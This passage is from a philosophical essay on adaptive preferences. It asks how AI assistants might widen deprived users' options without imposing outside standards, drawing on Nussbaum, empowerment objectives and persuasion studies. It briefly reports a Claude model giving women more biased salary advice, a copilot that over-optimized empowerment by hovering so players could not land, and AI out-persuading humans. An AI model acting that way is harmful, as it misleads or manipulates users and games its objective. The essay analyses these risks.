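A standard can also miss people who are badly off, and the minimal one is more likely to do so. Nussbaum's list falls in between. She says it is a partial account for political purposes, not a complete view of flourishing, but it requires far more than food and safety. The table compares the three.

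| | Minimal standard | Nussbaum's list | A full account of the good life |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Women near Mahabubnagar** | Finds them deprived | Finds them deprived | Finds them deprived |
| **Jayamma** | Misses the unequal pay and the husband's spending | Catches the pay, and the spending with some argument | Catches both, and may fault her for much else |
| **A contented disabled person** | Makes no judgement about the disability | Should find fault only with missing opportunities, though the early version did worse | May treat the disability itself as a misfortune |
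| **A woman who values purdah** | Objects only if she suffers violence or can't read | Objects if she couldn't live otherwise | May reject her way of life altogether |
| **The fasting nun** | Misjudges her if it considers only her weight | Accepts her fast, since she could eat | Depends on whether it values self-denial |

The minimal standard is also the easiest to defend to the people it would correct. The women near Mahabubnagar were glad of cleaner conditions afterwards, and hardly any religion or philosophy holds that involuntary hunger is good for people. A designer who wants an outside standard therefore has good reason to start with this one. But it doesn't cover Jayamma's acceptance of her husband's spending, which no fact or want of her own would change, and she may be typical. People usually already want to escape the most severe deprivations, but they more easily accept unequal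 shares of money and respect as normal.

A designer who extends the standard to cover her will misjudge more people like the Pirzada women. How much that matters depends on what the assistant does with its judgement. If it hides options from someone or works to change her values, she could lose a marriage or a job because of a wrong diagnosis. If it only mentions once that some couples pool their wages, a wrong diagnosis means only that she reads a sentence she didn't need.

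## Widening a person's options and leaving the choice to her

If an assistant tells Jayamma that some couples pool their wages, it has used an outside standard to choose what to mention, but it has left her to decide what to do about her husband. Nussbaum bases her political theory on the same distinction, making capability the goal and leaving functioning to choice.

Many women have not wanted some of the things on Nussbaum's list for themselves, so a political programme based on it goes against their preferences as well as men's. Making capability the goal softens this conflict, because nobody has to live by the list. Nussbaum claims only that this avoids paternalism "to some extent", and she is right to be cautious. The choice she wants to protect is an ideal that involves thinking critically about one's own life, and she admits that many people don't reason this way. A woman who turns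 down a job because it never seriously occurred to her that she could do it had the option, but she hardly made a choice in this sense.

### A formal model of benefit

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn the ideas of Sen and Nussbaum into a model for judging how AI systems treat people. They start with how someone converts what she has into what she does and is:

$$b = f(x;\,s,\,c)$$

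Here *x* is her resources, including information, *s* is the conditions of her society, and *c* is her own characteristics, such as strength and literacy. The function *f* is one way of using the resources, and *b* is the resulting combination of functionings. For example, to read library books, an old woman needs a library she can get to, good enough eyesight, the ability to read, and neighbours who don't object to her going.

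The set of all the combinations she could achieve is *Q*. Some of these leave her below an acceptable minimum in health, safety or another basic capability. The rest form a smaller set:

$$Q^* = \{\,b \in Q : r(b) \succeq \theta\,\}$$

The function *r* measures how well a combination does on each basic capability, and θ is the minimum for each. London and Heidari suggest taking the capabilities from Nussbaum's list.

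The model also distinguishes a person's considered values, which are her informed view of what makes a good life, from her passing preferences, which are whatever else influences her choices, such as a strong desire she hasn't thought through. Her best available lives are those in *Q* that no other available life beats by her considered values. She may have several, because she doesn't have to measure career, family and everything else on one scale.

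An AI system may affect someone only if it meets two conditions:

1. If she could live above all the basic minimums before, she still can.
2. For each of her best available lives, she still has one at least as good by her considered values.

Meeting both isn't enough to make the system good for her. London and Heidari call a benefit weak if it only lets her do something trivial, as when a smart speaker saves her from reaching for her phone. They call it meaningful if it improves her access to the basic capabilities or gives her a better life by her considered values. A benefit can therefore be meaningful by an outside standard or by her own.

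Overriding a person's choice is much harder to justify than widening her options. In an example adapted from the philosopher Alan Goldman, a man deep in conversation steps onto a downtown train when he means to go uptown, and his friend drags him off. The friend knows what the man would choose by his own values, the man is missing a fact, there is no time to tell him, and being dragged off is less bad for him than taking the wrong train. If any of these four conditions fails, the paternalism is unjustified. A son who installs a monitoring device in his mother's home for her safety acts wrongly if she cares more about her privacy.

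An assistant talking with its user can nearly always tell her the missing fact, so it will rarely meet the condition of having no time to do so. Steering the kiln worker towards equal pay without telling her would be plainly unjustified.

### Where Jayamma's adaptation belongs

If working on equal terms is one of the basic minimums and Jayamma had no work except at the kiln, no life open to her met all the minimums, so *Q*\* was empty. The condition about basic minimums protects only people who already meet them. For everyone else, London and Heidari add in a footnote a minimal duty not to worsen their access to the basic capabilities. An assistant that found Jayamma cheap rice would easily meet that duty. The rice would also be a meaningful benefit, since feeding her children was presumably among her considered values.

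The model also gives the assistant reasons to do more:

| What the assistant does | Her access to basic capabilities | Her best lives by her own values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds cheaper rice | Little change | Better, since the children eat more | Meaningful benefit |
| Tells her about a kiln that pays women equally | Better, if she could work there | Better, if the extra money helps the children | Meaningful benefit |
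| Explains how to claim a share of her husband's pay | Better, if the minimums cover it | No clear gain, if she thinks the money is his | Meaningful only by the outside standard |
| Stops showing her cheap shops until she asks for equal pay | Little change | Worse | Impermissible |

The case of the other kiln shows a mistake in London and Heidari's formula. They write that the most significant benefits lift someone above a minimum she could not reach before, but the formula counts an improvement only if it betters some life already in *Q*\*, and Jayamma's *Q*\* was empty. They could easily fix this by counting any change from an empty set to a non-empty one as an improvement. The mistake is minor, but it suggests that they were thinking mainly of people who are better off. They expect most adults' best lives to lie above the minimums, and make an exception for people in poverty or under severe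 oppression.

A more serious problem is that the model treats a person's considered values as fixed. If Jayamma had never thought about her husband's spending, a designer could say that her acceptance of it was not a considered value. But if she heard the facts, thought them over and still believed that a man's wages are his own, that belief would have the same authority in the model as a novelist's love of quiet mornings.

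A designer could instead put her adaptation among her characteristics, *c*. This makes sense for some of the women who watched Lila Datania's videos. A woman who is sure she can't learn about health may be unable to train as a health worker even when a place is open. She lacks the capability, and building her confidence widens her options. But Jayamma's belief about her husband's wages doesn't stop her from doing anything she is trying to do. If designers could treat any value they disliked as a missing ability, they could justify changing whatever they wanted about people as assistance.

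### Empowerment as a goal for AI

Some AI researchers hope to widen people's options without a list of capabilities or a theory of anyone's values. They train assistants to increase a person's *empowerment*, a measure that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the most information that her actions can carry about later states of the world:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A\mid s)} I(A;\,S_T \mid s)$$

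*A* is a sequence of actions that starts in state *s*, and *S_T* is the state of the world *T* steps later. *I* is their mutual information, which measures in bits how much the final state reveals about the actions. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions. If she ends up in the same place whatever she does, the final state reveals nothing and her empowerment is zero. It is also zero if a coin toss decides where she ends up. When every sequence of actions has one certain result, the formula reduces to

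$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \log_2 N$$

where *N* is the number of distinguishable states she can reach. A person who can reach eight states has three bits of empowerment.

Because the formula doesn't include wants, an assistant that follows it never tries to infer what the kiln worker wants, so it can't mistake her resignation for a real preference. This makes the idea look promising for people whose wants have adapted to deprivation.

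*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compared this approach with inferring people's goals. In its simulation, heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person on a grid, and an assistant could move the blocks but wasn't told which square she wanted to reach. An assistant that inferred her goal from her moves always succeeded if it had only two candidate goals and one was right. It succeeded 55% of the time if neither was right, and 50% if it treated every square as a candidate. The empowering assistant always succeeded, though the person took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 under the best version of goal inference. Goal inference failed when the assistant mistakenly put a block on the goal. The person then stopped beside the block, so the assistant had no more moves to infer her goal from. An assistant would have much the same problem with the kiln worker who has stopped asking for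 better pay.

Du and colleagues also had 20 people share the controls with an AI copilot in Lunar Lander, a game in which players try to land a spacecraft between two flags. Players landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot's training rewarded a rough substitute for empowerment, and 17% of the time when it didn't. When the researchers gave this reward too much weight, the copilot kept the craft hovering, so players couldn't land.

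Many good things in life require giving up other options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis et al., 2024) gives the example of a family that decides to have a child. They will have far fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't discourage them for that reason. Similarly, a woman who trains as a nurse for three years gives up many other ways to spend that time.

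Myers and colleagues made the method work in more complicated settings. They tested it in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated cook that imitated human play rather than a real person. In the most cramped kitchen, the cook and the empowering assistant scored 91 together, compared with 39 when the assistant inferred the cook's rewards and 69 when it acted at random. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) extends the idea to coding assistants, which may start with a helpful suggestion and then write functions the programmer didn't intend. Its method trains them without human feedback, by rewarding help that gives the programmer's own actions more influence over what happens next.

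These results are encouraging for people who know what they want when the machine lacks that information. None of the experiments involved people who had come to want less because of deprivation.

### Six bad jobs or one school

Suppose the kiln worker can reach two states, her present job and no job. Her empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. An assistant could find her six more jobs at other kilns, all with the same low pay and heavy loads, which would give her eight reachable states and raise her empowerment to 3 bits. Or it could find her one route into schooling, which would give her three states and only 1.58 bits. An assistant that maximized empowerment would choose the six bad jobs over the schooling.

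Defenders of the measure can reply that it should count states further in the future. If schooling led to ten new occupations, the kiln worker could eventually reach twelve states, or 3.58 bits, and schooling would score higher. This reply explains part of the value of education without assuming that education is good in itself. But the result depends on how far ahead the assistant looks and on how many jobs the other kilns can offer. Twenty more kiln jobs would again score higher than schooling. Looking further ahead also adds little to the score of goods that don't open up many new states, such as being treated with respect at work.

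Another reply is that six near-identical jobs should count as one, but someone must then decide which differences matter. The kilns may look the same to a passing official, but a woman who works at one may care a great deal that another has shade, a decent foreman or a shorter walk home. And if the six jobs count as one, they only tie with schooling at 1.58 bits.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, also think the information measure is missing something, since it doesn't refer to goals. They propose to measure a person's power as

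$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

*C_g* is her chance of attaining goal *g* if she pursued it, reduced for any delay. The parameter ζ, which they prefer to set at 2, gives extra weight to goals she can attain reliably. Their paper is theoretical, but it shows that this measure would avoid some mistakes. People choose badly from very long menus, so an assistant that allowed for this would eventually stop adding options. In their simplest case, with ζ at 2, the best number of options is about $e^{\beta}-1$, where β again measures how reliably someone picks what she prefers. This gives about six options when β = 2.

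A shorter menu may still leave out the school. If the kiln worker can attain any one of *k* goals with certainty, the new formula also gives log₂ *k*, so the six jobs still score higher than schooling by the same amount. Heitzig and Potham require this with an axiom they call neutrality, which makes power depend only on how attainable her goals are, not on which goals they are.

They mention a compromise in which the assistant learns about people's actual goals and weights the possible goals accordingly. Suppose the kiln worker's two original options have a weight of 1 each and the six kiln jobs have 0.1 each, because they add so little. Adding the jobs gives her log₂ 2.6, or 1.38 bits. Adding schooling instead gives her 1.58 bits if its weight is 1, but only 1.14 if its weight is 0.2, so schooling scores higher only if its weight is above 0.6. If the assistant learns the weights from her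 own behaviour, schooling may well get a low one, since she has never asked about it. If the weights come from what other people want, or from the assistant's designer, they are an outside standard because they don't come from her wants.

London and Heidari would say that the six jobs are at most a weak benefit and that schooling is a meaningful one. That seems right, but when a woman places no value on schooling, they can make this judgment only because education is on the list of basic capabilities.

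### One person's options and another's

The kiln worker also shares a home with her husband, and widening one person's options can narrow the other's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this in a simulated grid with a user, a bystander and an assistant that served only the user. They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of assistant powers, and trained the assistant either to infer the user's goal or to increase the user's empowerment. They checked whether the bystander had less control than with an assistant that acted at random.

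The bystander had less control in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the assistant's powers and objective. Both extremes came from assistants that could move any block and freeze the bystander for three steps. The assistant that inferred the user's goal disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts, and the one that maximized the user's empowerment did so in 27%. The first probably treated the bystander's movements as interference. Assistants also harmed the bystander by neglect. In one layout, she started in a corner behind a block that the assistant never moved because the user had nothing to gain.

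If the phone belongs to the husband, an assistant that helps him move the family's savings into his own account gives him more options and his wife fewer, even if neither he nor the developer means her harm. Yang and colleagues tried adding a bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the change increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user achieved less.

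An equal sum doesn't settle what the couple owe each other. If the wife's assistant helps her get half the household's money, her husband loses control over that half, and by this measure he may count as a disempowered bystander. Most people would say he never had a right to that much control.

Heitzig and Potham deal with this partly by giving more weight to whoever has less power. They combine individual power as

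$$P = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where a higher ξ protects the weaker person more. Let ξ be 1, and suppose the husband has 3 bits of power and the wife 1. Then *P* is 0.68. If he loses one bit and she gains one, they have 2 each and *P* rises to 1. An assistant with this objective would have a reason to help Jayamma get a share of the money. That reason rests on a view about fairness between people, which the designer would have to defend to the husband.

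### Options she never uses

A person whose wants have adapted may ignore new options, even if an assistant opens exactly the right ones. The value the assistant assigns to an unused option depends on which measure it uses. Myers and colleagues calculate *effective* empowerment, which is based on how the person behaves rather than on the most influence she could have. This makes it much easier to estimate, and it directs help towards the things people are trying to do.

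For the kiln worker, effective empowerment brings back the original problem. If she always goes to the kiln, her choices carry no information and her effective empowerment is zero. If a school place opens and she would take it one time in a hundred, the measure rises to only 0.08 bits. If she would never take it, the measure stays at zero, and an assistant that maximizes it has no reason to find her a place. The older measure would rise by 0.58 bits whether or not she used the place. So would Heitzig and Potham's, if she could certainly get the schooling by trying, because it is based on what she could attain if she wanted to.

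An unused option can also be worth having. A woman who could leave for another kiln has more leverage with her foreman, even if she never leaves. She may change her mind later, as some women in the Indian bank-account experiment did. Many people do use new options quickly, as Vasanti did once she had somewhere to go. If lack of information and opportunity explains most of the cases philosophers attribute to adaptation, widening options is the most useful thing an assistant can do for most deprived people.

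The assistant's powers are a tighter limit. It can tell the kiln worker which employers pay women equally and help her apply to them, but it can't create such an employer. London and Heidari point out that it is always an ethical question whether to add to someone's resources, develop her abilities or reform the society around her. An assistant on a phone can do the first two much more easily than the third, and the kiln's wages are mostly a problem for social reform.

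To choose which options to open, the AI still has to look beyond her current wants, and it sometimes needs an outside standard, but a mistaken suggestion does her little harm if she can ignore it. The option has to stay open, and the AI shouldn't treat one refusal as final, because people's choices can change within two weeks.

It is harder to help someone this way if she understands an option and still declines it. London and Heidari would respect a person's choice to live below a basic minimum when she is really free to live above it. That is right for a fasting nun, but a resigned woman would be treated the same way because she also says no. The woman who no longer values extra pay would hear about the better-paid job, understand the odds and stay where she was. The assistant wouldn't be entrenching her preference, because she would know about the alternative and could take it whenever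 she liked, but her refusal wouldn't show why she had turned the job down.

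## Reasoning with the person about what she wants

The simplest way to find out why a woman turned down a job is to ask her. Some philosophers would take this approach to deprived people's wants in general. They think an adviser who suspects that deprivation has shaped a person's want should talk it over with her rather than simply accept it or try to correct it. The adviser should also be ready to find that she was right.

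### From suspicion to conversation

Khader calls her version of this *deliberative perfectionism*. She designed it for development agencies and other public institutions, and it has roughly four steps:

1. People from different cultures work out a shared idea of basic flourishing. It stays vague and minimal, and doesn't depend on any one religion or metaphysics.
2. A practitioner notices that someone's preference seems to conflict with that idea, and that she formed it in bad conditions. The practitioner now has a suspicion but not a diagnosis.
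3. The practitioner asks her about the preference, and her answer can show that the suspicion was wrong.
4. If the suspicion survives, the two of them decide together what would improve her life and how to bring it about, without coercion.

One of Khader's cases is a woman who risks catching HIV from her husband because she doesn't want to anger him. Almost everyone would agree that avoiding a deadly disease is part of basic flourishing, so a health worker has good grounds to question her choice. The worker might guess that she cares little about her health, or can't stand up for herself, and send her on a course about self-respect. But if the worker asks, she may explain that her husband's anger could cost her the income she lives on and her physical safety. She has accepted one danger to avoid others that are more immediate. The course might lead her to confront him while she is still exposed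 to those dangers. Instead of trying to change how much she values her health, the worker should discuss what would make it safer for her to refuse him, such as money of her own or somewhere to go.

Khader still counts some choices of this kind as adaptive preferences. According to Lemay's *Erreur de diagnostic* (2020), Khader's standard case is someone who has internalized her oppression, such as a woman who eats less than her husband because she thinks she deserves less. But Khader also includes people who follow an oppressive norm while remaining critical of it, people who give up one good to keep another, and people who lack information. She suspects that the standard case may be rare. One could object, as Baber would, that the preferences of the woman who fears her husband are fine and only her options are bad. But whether we call her preferences adaptive matters little if the conversation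 leads the worker to the right remedy.

Without such a conversation, an observer can misread what people value. Few women in one Bangladeshi community took part in a literacy programme, and Nussbaum interpreted this as a sign that they didn't value education. According to Lemay, the political scientist Brooke Ackerly did her own research on the case and found that the women were putting their children's education ahead of their own, and making sacrifices for it, because they thought it would bring greater economic security. An adviser who accepted Nussbaum's interpretation would have tried to persuade them that education was valuable, which they already believed.

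Asking people also reduces the number of mistakes an assistant makes at scale. Take again the assistant that suspects 70 million of its users of having lowered wants and is right about only 22.5 million of them. Suppose a question or two clears 80% of the people it wrongly suspected, and also clears 10% of the others by mistake. About 9.5 million wrong suspicions and 20 million correct ones remain, so the assistant is now right about two-thirds of the time, up from one-third. Unfortunately, the people who have adapted most deeply are also the most likely to give an answer that clears them. If the questions clear 60% of the people it was right about, only 9 million of them remain, and the assistant is wrong slightly more often than right. (All these figures are invented.)

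### How vague an idea of flourishing can be

Khader's method requires an idea of flourishing vague enough for people from very different cultures to accept. Like the minimal standard, though, an idea that vague covers hunger and violence but not how spouses divide their wages. A practitioner who asks Jayamma about her husband's spending is therefore probably relying on a fuller idea of flourishing than the one everybody accepted.

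Lemay has a related doubt. Khader leaves the content of flourishing to a future deliberation, which avoids the objections critics made to particular items on Nussbaum's list but also gives less guidance. Lemay generally supports Khader's approach but isn't convinced that it needs a cross-cultural conception of the good. She thinks intervening in someone's preferences can be legitimate if it respects that person's agency and pays attention to who holds power in the conversation. That is a good condition on how to talk to Jayamma, but it doesn't explain why anyone should bring up her husband's wages rather than her taste in music. Some view of what tends to matter in a life has to guide that choice.

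Lemay also warns that diagnosing a person with adaptive preferences can lead others to stop treating her as a moral agent, so that nobody takes her word for anything. An assistant with a memory could easily make this mistake. If it records that a user has adaptive preferences about her household, it may discount whatever she says about her marriage for years, including things she has thought through. Storing what she said and when she said it would be safer.

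Even a respectful discussion can damage the sacred values that Engel describes. In *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice*, she wants practitioners to count that damage when they decide whether to intervene at all. An assistant can sometimes avoid it by discussing practices related to the value instead of the value itself. For example, if a woman regards obeying her husband as a religious duty, asking how much money it would take for her to disobey him is insulting, but asking whether women she respects in her faith keep some of their own earnings probably isn't. But advisers can't leave every sacred value alone, because husbands and village elders may have declared a rule sacred so that nobody would question it.

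### An adviser that argues back

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, tries to start from each user's own aspirations instead of a shared idea of flourishing. He prefers personalized AI advisers, which would help each person live better by her own standards, to generic ones, which would give everyone utilitarian or Calvinist advice. This is partly because few people would choose an adviser that ignored their values, and partly because a generic adviser can't adapt when the user has good reason to change her mind.

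Lang's adviser would learn about its user from interviews, questionnaires and perhaps her digital records. It would build one model of her as she is now and another of her *aspirational self*, the person she would like to be, and then try to narrow the gap between the two. If a lapsed vegetarian asked whether to eat the meat a generous host had cooked, the adviser would look for the answer that would bring him closer to eating as he thinks he should.

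Suppose he replies that he has no such ambition. The adviser may have misunderstood him from the beginning, he may have changed his mind, or he may still think he should give up meat and be making excuses. Lang calls the difficulty of choosing between a person's earlier and later values the *Anchoring Problem*. An adviser that holds the man to his original values could ignore a real change of mind, but if it accepts whatever he said most recently, it will give in whenever his resolve weakens.

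Lang's answer is *co-reasoning*, a continuing discussion in which the adviser and the user must both give reasons. The adviser contributes its record of what she has said and done, and she contributes what only she can know about her own life. If her stated values, aspirations and behaviour don't match, the adviser says so and asks why. It expects her to keep a value unless something has changed, and it asks for a fuller explanation when a change is sudden, large and hard to account for. She has to justify her claim that she has changed, but not the new value itself. The adviser can't veto anything, though it may decline to update its picture of her until they have discussed the change further.

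This could help many deprived people. A mother might say that girls should study as long as boys do, but keep her daughter at home to cook. A purely personalized assistant might treat that choice as her real preference, whereas Lang's adviser would ask about the mismatch. She might answer that nobody else can look after the baby, and they could then discuss childcare.

Jayamma's acceptance of her husband's spending is harder for Lang. If she accepts it now and doesn't aspire to anything different, her two selves agree, and the adviser has no gap to close. Lang says his adviser would tell people only what it thinks they would tell themselves if they were more like the people they wished to be, and never what is good or right as such.

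The rule about sudden changes also has a drawback. An adviser that had known the women near Mahabubnagar for years would have asked them for a good explanation when they started making demands, and the government programme had given them one. But a woman who has only just begun to think she deserves better may not have her reasons ready, and a patient adviser that keeps asking for them could talk her out of the idea.

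### Becoming someone who wants more

Lang takes his account of how values change from the philosopher Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018). Callard distinguishes two ways in which a person's desires can conflict. A visitor with one day in a town may have to choose between a hike and a concert, but loving music doesn't make it harder to love hiking. In the other kind of conflict, which Callard calls intrinsic, the desires directly oppose each other. When the lapsed vegetarian thinks as a vegetarian, the taste of meat doesn't count as a reason to eat it at all, but when he is hungry and can smell dinner, it does. He can't weigh one outlook against the other because he can't fully adopt both at once.

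One of the two outlooks is usually dominant, meaning that he endorses it when he deliberates, and he is weak-willed if he acts on the other. An *aspirant*, by contrast, is trying to acquire a value that she doesn't yet fully have, so she can't fully see why it matters. Callard calls her reasons *proleptic*, meaning that they partly make sense to her now but also anticipate an understanding she will have only later. One of the women who watched Lila Datania's videos might have signed up to train as a health worker for the wage, and also because she suspected the work had something more in it than she could yet describe. Teachers and friends can help an aspirant, but Callard insists that nobody can implant a love of music in someone else.

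Aspiration would resolve the dilemma for anyone already aspiring to something new. A woman who has begun is working towards a want she doesn't yet have, and because she is doing this herself, the want doesn't come from an outside standard. An assistant could find her a course, remind her why she enrolled, and encourage her when it got dull. But the most thoroughly adapted people haven't begun. Something could prompt them to, as the videos perhaps did for some viewers, but whoever chooses the video has some influence over what they come to want.

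People can also aspire to less. The wife in Friedman's example, who wishes she didn't mind washing the dishes, endorses obedience when she deliberates, so obedience is her dominant outlook. Lang thinks an adviser should support the dominant outlook by default, which here means helping her become more obedient. He allows for exceptions, such as Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while sincerely believing that it is wrong. Huck's sympathy for Jim was the beginning of better values rather than a weakness, and the wife's dislike of washing the dishes might be something similar.

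But readers know which of Huck's outlooks deserves encouragement because they know that slavery is wrong. An adviser working only from Huck's values could see that he felt guilty and was fond of Jim, but not whether he was failing to live up to his principles or outgrowing them. Lang suggests treating guilt as a sign, though not proof, of weakness of will, but in Huck's case that sign would have been misleading.

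Lang is more hopeful about bad values. He thinks co-reasoning makes people examine themselves, and that bad values may tend not to last long under examination. Khader relies on a similar hope, since her perfectionism, as Lemay explains, assumes that people naturally tend to seek basic flourishing. Khader admits that some people don't, and considers them the difficult cases for her theory. If most people do come to want more for themselves when they have time, facts and good company, then it matters little whether an adviser starts from flourishing or from aspirations. Philosophy can't establish whether they do, and the evidence that women take better options once they believe in them, though encouraging, mostly concerns people who already wanted more.

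### A conversation with Jayamma

Jayamma is a real person, but the following conversation is invented. It uses her circumstances as Nussbaum describes them, including that she did all the housework.

She asks the assistant where rice is cheapest this week. It tells her, then asks whether anyone else reads her messages, because it would like to ask about money at home. She says nobody does. It asks whether money is short only this month. She says money is always short, and she is worried that her younger son will have to leave school. So far the assistant has answered her question first and relied only on what she wants.

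The assistant asks her, "If the kiln paid you what it pays the men, and you were sure of keeping your job, would you take it?" She says anybody would, but the kiln doesn't pay women that. The assistant tells her that Indian law has required equal pay for the same work since the 1970s. It adds that a complaint could take a long time and that the owner might fire her for making one. It has found another kiln an hour away whose managers say they pay women the same rate as men, and it offers to help her ask about work there. She takes the phone number but doubts she can travel so far and still cook. The assistant hasn't needed an outside standard yet, because her wish to keep her son in school is reason enough to look for more money.

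The same wish justifies one question about her husband. The assistant says that his wages would more than cover the school fees, and asks whether she has ever thought of asking him for some of the money. She answers that the money is his and that she would rather carry more bricks.

If the assistant goes on from here, it brings in an outside standard. She has heard the relevant fact, seen how it bears on something she cares about, and given her answer. If the assistant now asks whether she thinks the arrangement is fair, it asks because its designers think that a wife who supports the children has a claim on her husband's pay, or at least that the matter deserves a second thought. Suppose it asks, and she says that this is just how things are and that she doesn't want to discuss her husband. The assistant says that it won't raise the subject again, that she can whenever she likes, and that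 it will look for a kiln closer to home.

Designers can check whether a question like the one about fairness depends on an outside standard by reversing the case. A man might say that he gives his wife all his wages and keeps nothing, and that this is just how things are. If the assistant would let his remark pass but asks Jayamma to think again, it is applying a view about what women are owed. That view may well be right, and Jayamma's responsibility for both the children and the housework supports it here. But the designers should be prepared to state it and defend it to her.

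Her refusal is also hard to interpret. She might have a settled conviction, or she might be loyal, embarrassed, afraid of him or simply tired. More questions might reveal which, but she has asked the assistant to stop. If it respects that, it gives up some chance of discovering that she wanted help.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, includes guidance for situations like this. It tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, but also to give weight to their long-term flourishing, not only their immediate interests. It describes manipulation and flattery as harmful, and paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful. It tells Claude to volunteer information the user would probably want. It also says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing,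 something has probably gone wrong.

A model that followed this document would find Jayamma the rice, probably mention the law and the other kiln, and stop talking about her husband when she asked it to. The document doesn't settle whether the model should have mentioned him in the first place. Like Khader, Anthropic uses a deliberately loose idea of flourishing and leaves the decision to the person. But Khader derives the idea from cross-cultural deliberation, while Anthropic refers Claude to humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a good presence in someone's life. This is a problem because that wisdom includes many proverbs telling wives not to ask about money.

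OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec is closer to Lang's view. Under it, the assistant should help people make their own best decisions. If a person's proposal seems to conflict with her broader goals, the assistant should briefly say so and then respect her wishes. Keeping her son in school is one of Jayamma's goals, so the assistant could mention both the men's rate and her husband's wages. If she had no goal that more money would serve, the assistant would have no reason under this rule to mention either.

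The Model Spec also forbids the assistant to steer people in pursuit of its own agenda, and counts selective emphasis and omission as ways of steering. That is a sensible rule against propaganda, but it is less useful here because somebody has to decide whether the neutral course is to tell Jayamma about couples who pool their wages or to say nothing. Telling her emphasizes one way of running a household, and saying nothing omits it.

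Neither document shows how the models behave. In Born and colleagues' experiments on salary advice, a Claude model produced the widest gap between women and men, though nothing in Anthropic's constitution recommends that women ask for less.

### Agreement that the AI produced

If Jayamma had agreed to ask her husband for money, that would not by itself show that the assistant was right to bring it up, because she might have agreed only because the assistant was persuasive. Lang calls this the *interference problem*. People tend to give machines more authority than they deserve, and a user who thinks the assistant knows her better than she knows herself may accept false claims about what she values, then make them true by living by them.

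Evidence on persuasion gives good reason to worry. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online with another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received a few facts about the participant, such as age, sex and politics. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was more persuasive than the human debaters 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without them, it had no clear advantage.

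Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much larger set of experiments for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Unlike in the smaller study, tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. Special training and instructions to fill the conversation with information increased persuasion more, but the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models less accurate. By June 2026, Hackenburg and co-authors had reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

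These studies measured opinions on public issues and gifts of money, not what poor people think they deserve. Jayamma's view of her marriage might be much harder to change than someone's view of a tax. But she would be talking in private to a system that can beat expert debaters, with nobody there to argue the other side.

Bayes' rule shows why persuasiveness makes agreement less informative. Let *G* be the claim that a change would be good for her, and *E* the event that she agrees to it. Then

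$$\frac{P(G\mid E)}{P(\neg G\mid E)}=\frac{P(G)}{P(\neg G)}\times\frac{P(E\mid G)}{P(E\mid \neg G)}$$

Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that the change would be good for her. With a plain-spoken adviser, she would agree 70% of the time if it were good for her and 20% of the time if it weren't. Her agreement would then raise the probability that it is good for her from 50% to 78%. With a very persuasive adviser, she might agree 95% of the time if it were good for her and 85% of the time if it weren't. Her agreement would then raise the probability only to 53%, while her refusal would lower it to 25%. So a persuasive assistant has reason to be suspicious of her agreement but still take her refusal seriously.

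The formula doesn't define what is good for her. Someone who thinks that what is good for her is getting whatever she wants, including wants she acquired a minute ago, will find nothing wrong with the persuasive adviser. This is another reason to doubt this simple theory of well-being.

### Being glad afterwards

People often defend a change of this kind on the grounds that the person was glad of it later. Nussbaum, for example, cites the women near Mahabubnagar, who would not have gone back. But a wife whom an assistant had patiently talked into obedience might also be grateful. The same formula applies here, with *E* now meaning that the person endorses the change afterwards. If a successful change of wants nearly always produces endorsement, endorsement does little to separate good changes from bad ones.

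People can also be reasonably glad they made a choice that wasn't the best one. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Harman considers a teenager deciding whether to have a baby now. If she does, she will come to love the child, and because of that love she won't wish she had waited. It doesn't follow that she should have the baby now, since waiting might still have been better.

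Still, a person's later endorsement of a change is some evidence for it, because people do sometimes regret changes. Hamida Khala regretted giving up the veil, and some of the Claude users who acted against their own values came back and said they regretted it. When people in similar positions often regret a change, one person's gladness about it is stronger evidence.

An assistant could also ask the person, before a change, what would count as success. The kiln worker might say that changing jobs will have been worth it if her son is still in school in a year and she isn't too tired to cook. A year later, she can judge the change by that standard and by what she wants now. If it was worth it by both, the case for it is much stronger. If it was worth it only by her new wants, the assistant may have improved her life or may only have changed what she wants from it. The test is limited by her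 earlier expectations, since someone who expects very little may set the standard too low or leave out the most important benefit. But it is hard for an assistant to manipulate, because it can't change what she said a year ago.

Testimony from people who have lived both ways can help too. John Stuart Mill proposed in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that the better of two pleasures is the one that almost everyone who knows both prefers. His test is less reliable for ways of life, because people may, like Elster's labourer, prefer wherever they happen to live. Comparing people who moved in opposite directions reduces this problem. Suppose 85% of women who went from unpaid work at home to a job prefer the job. If 80% of women who went the other way prefer being at home, both groups may simply have adapted to where they ended up. If 80% of the second group would rather have a job, adaptation can't explain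 why the groups agree. The result would still need careful interpretation, since people usually have reasons for moving and the groups may differ in other ways.

### Keeping the conversation honest

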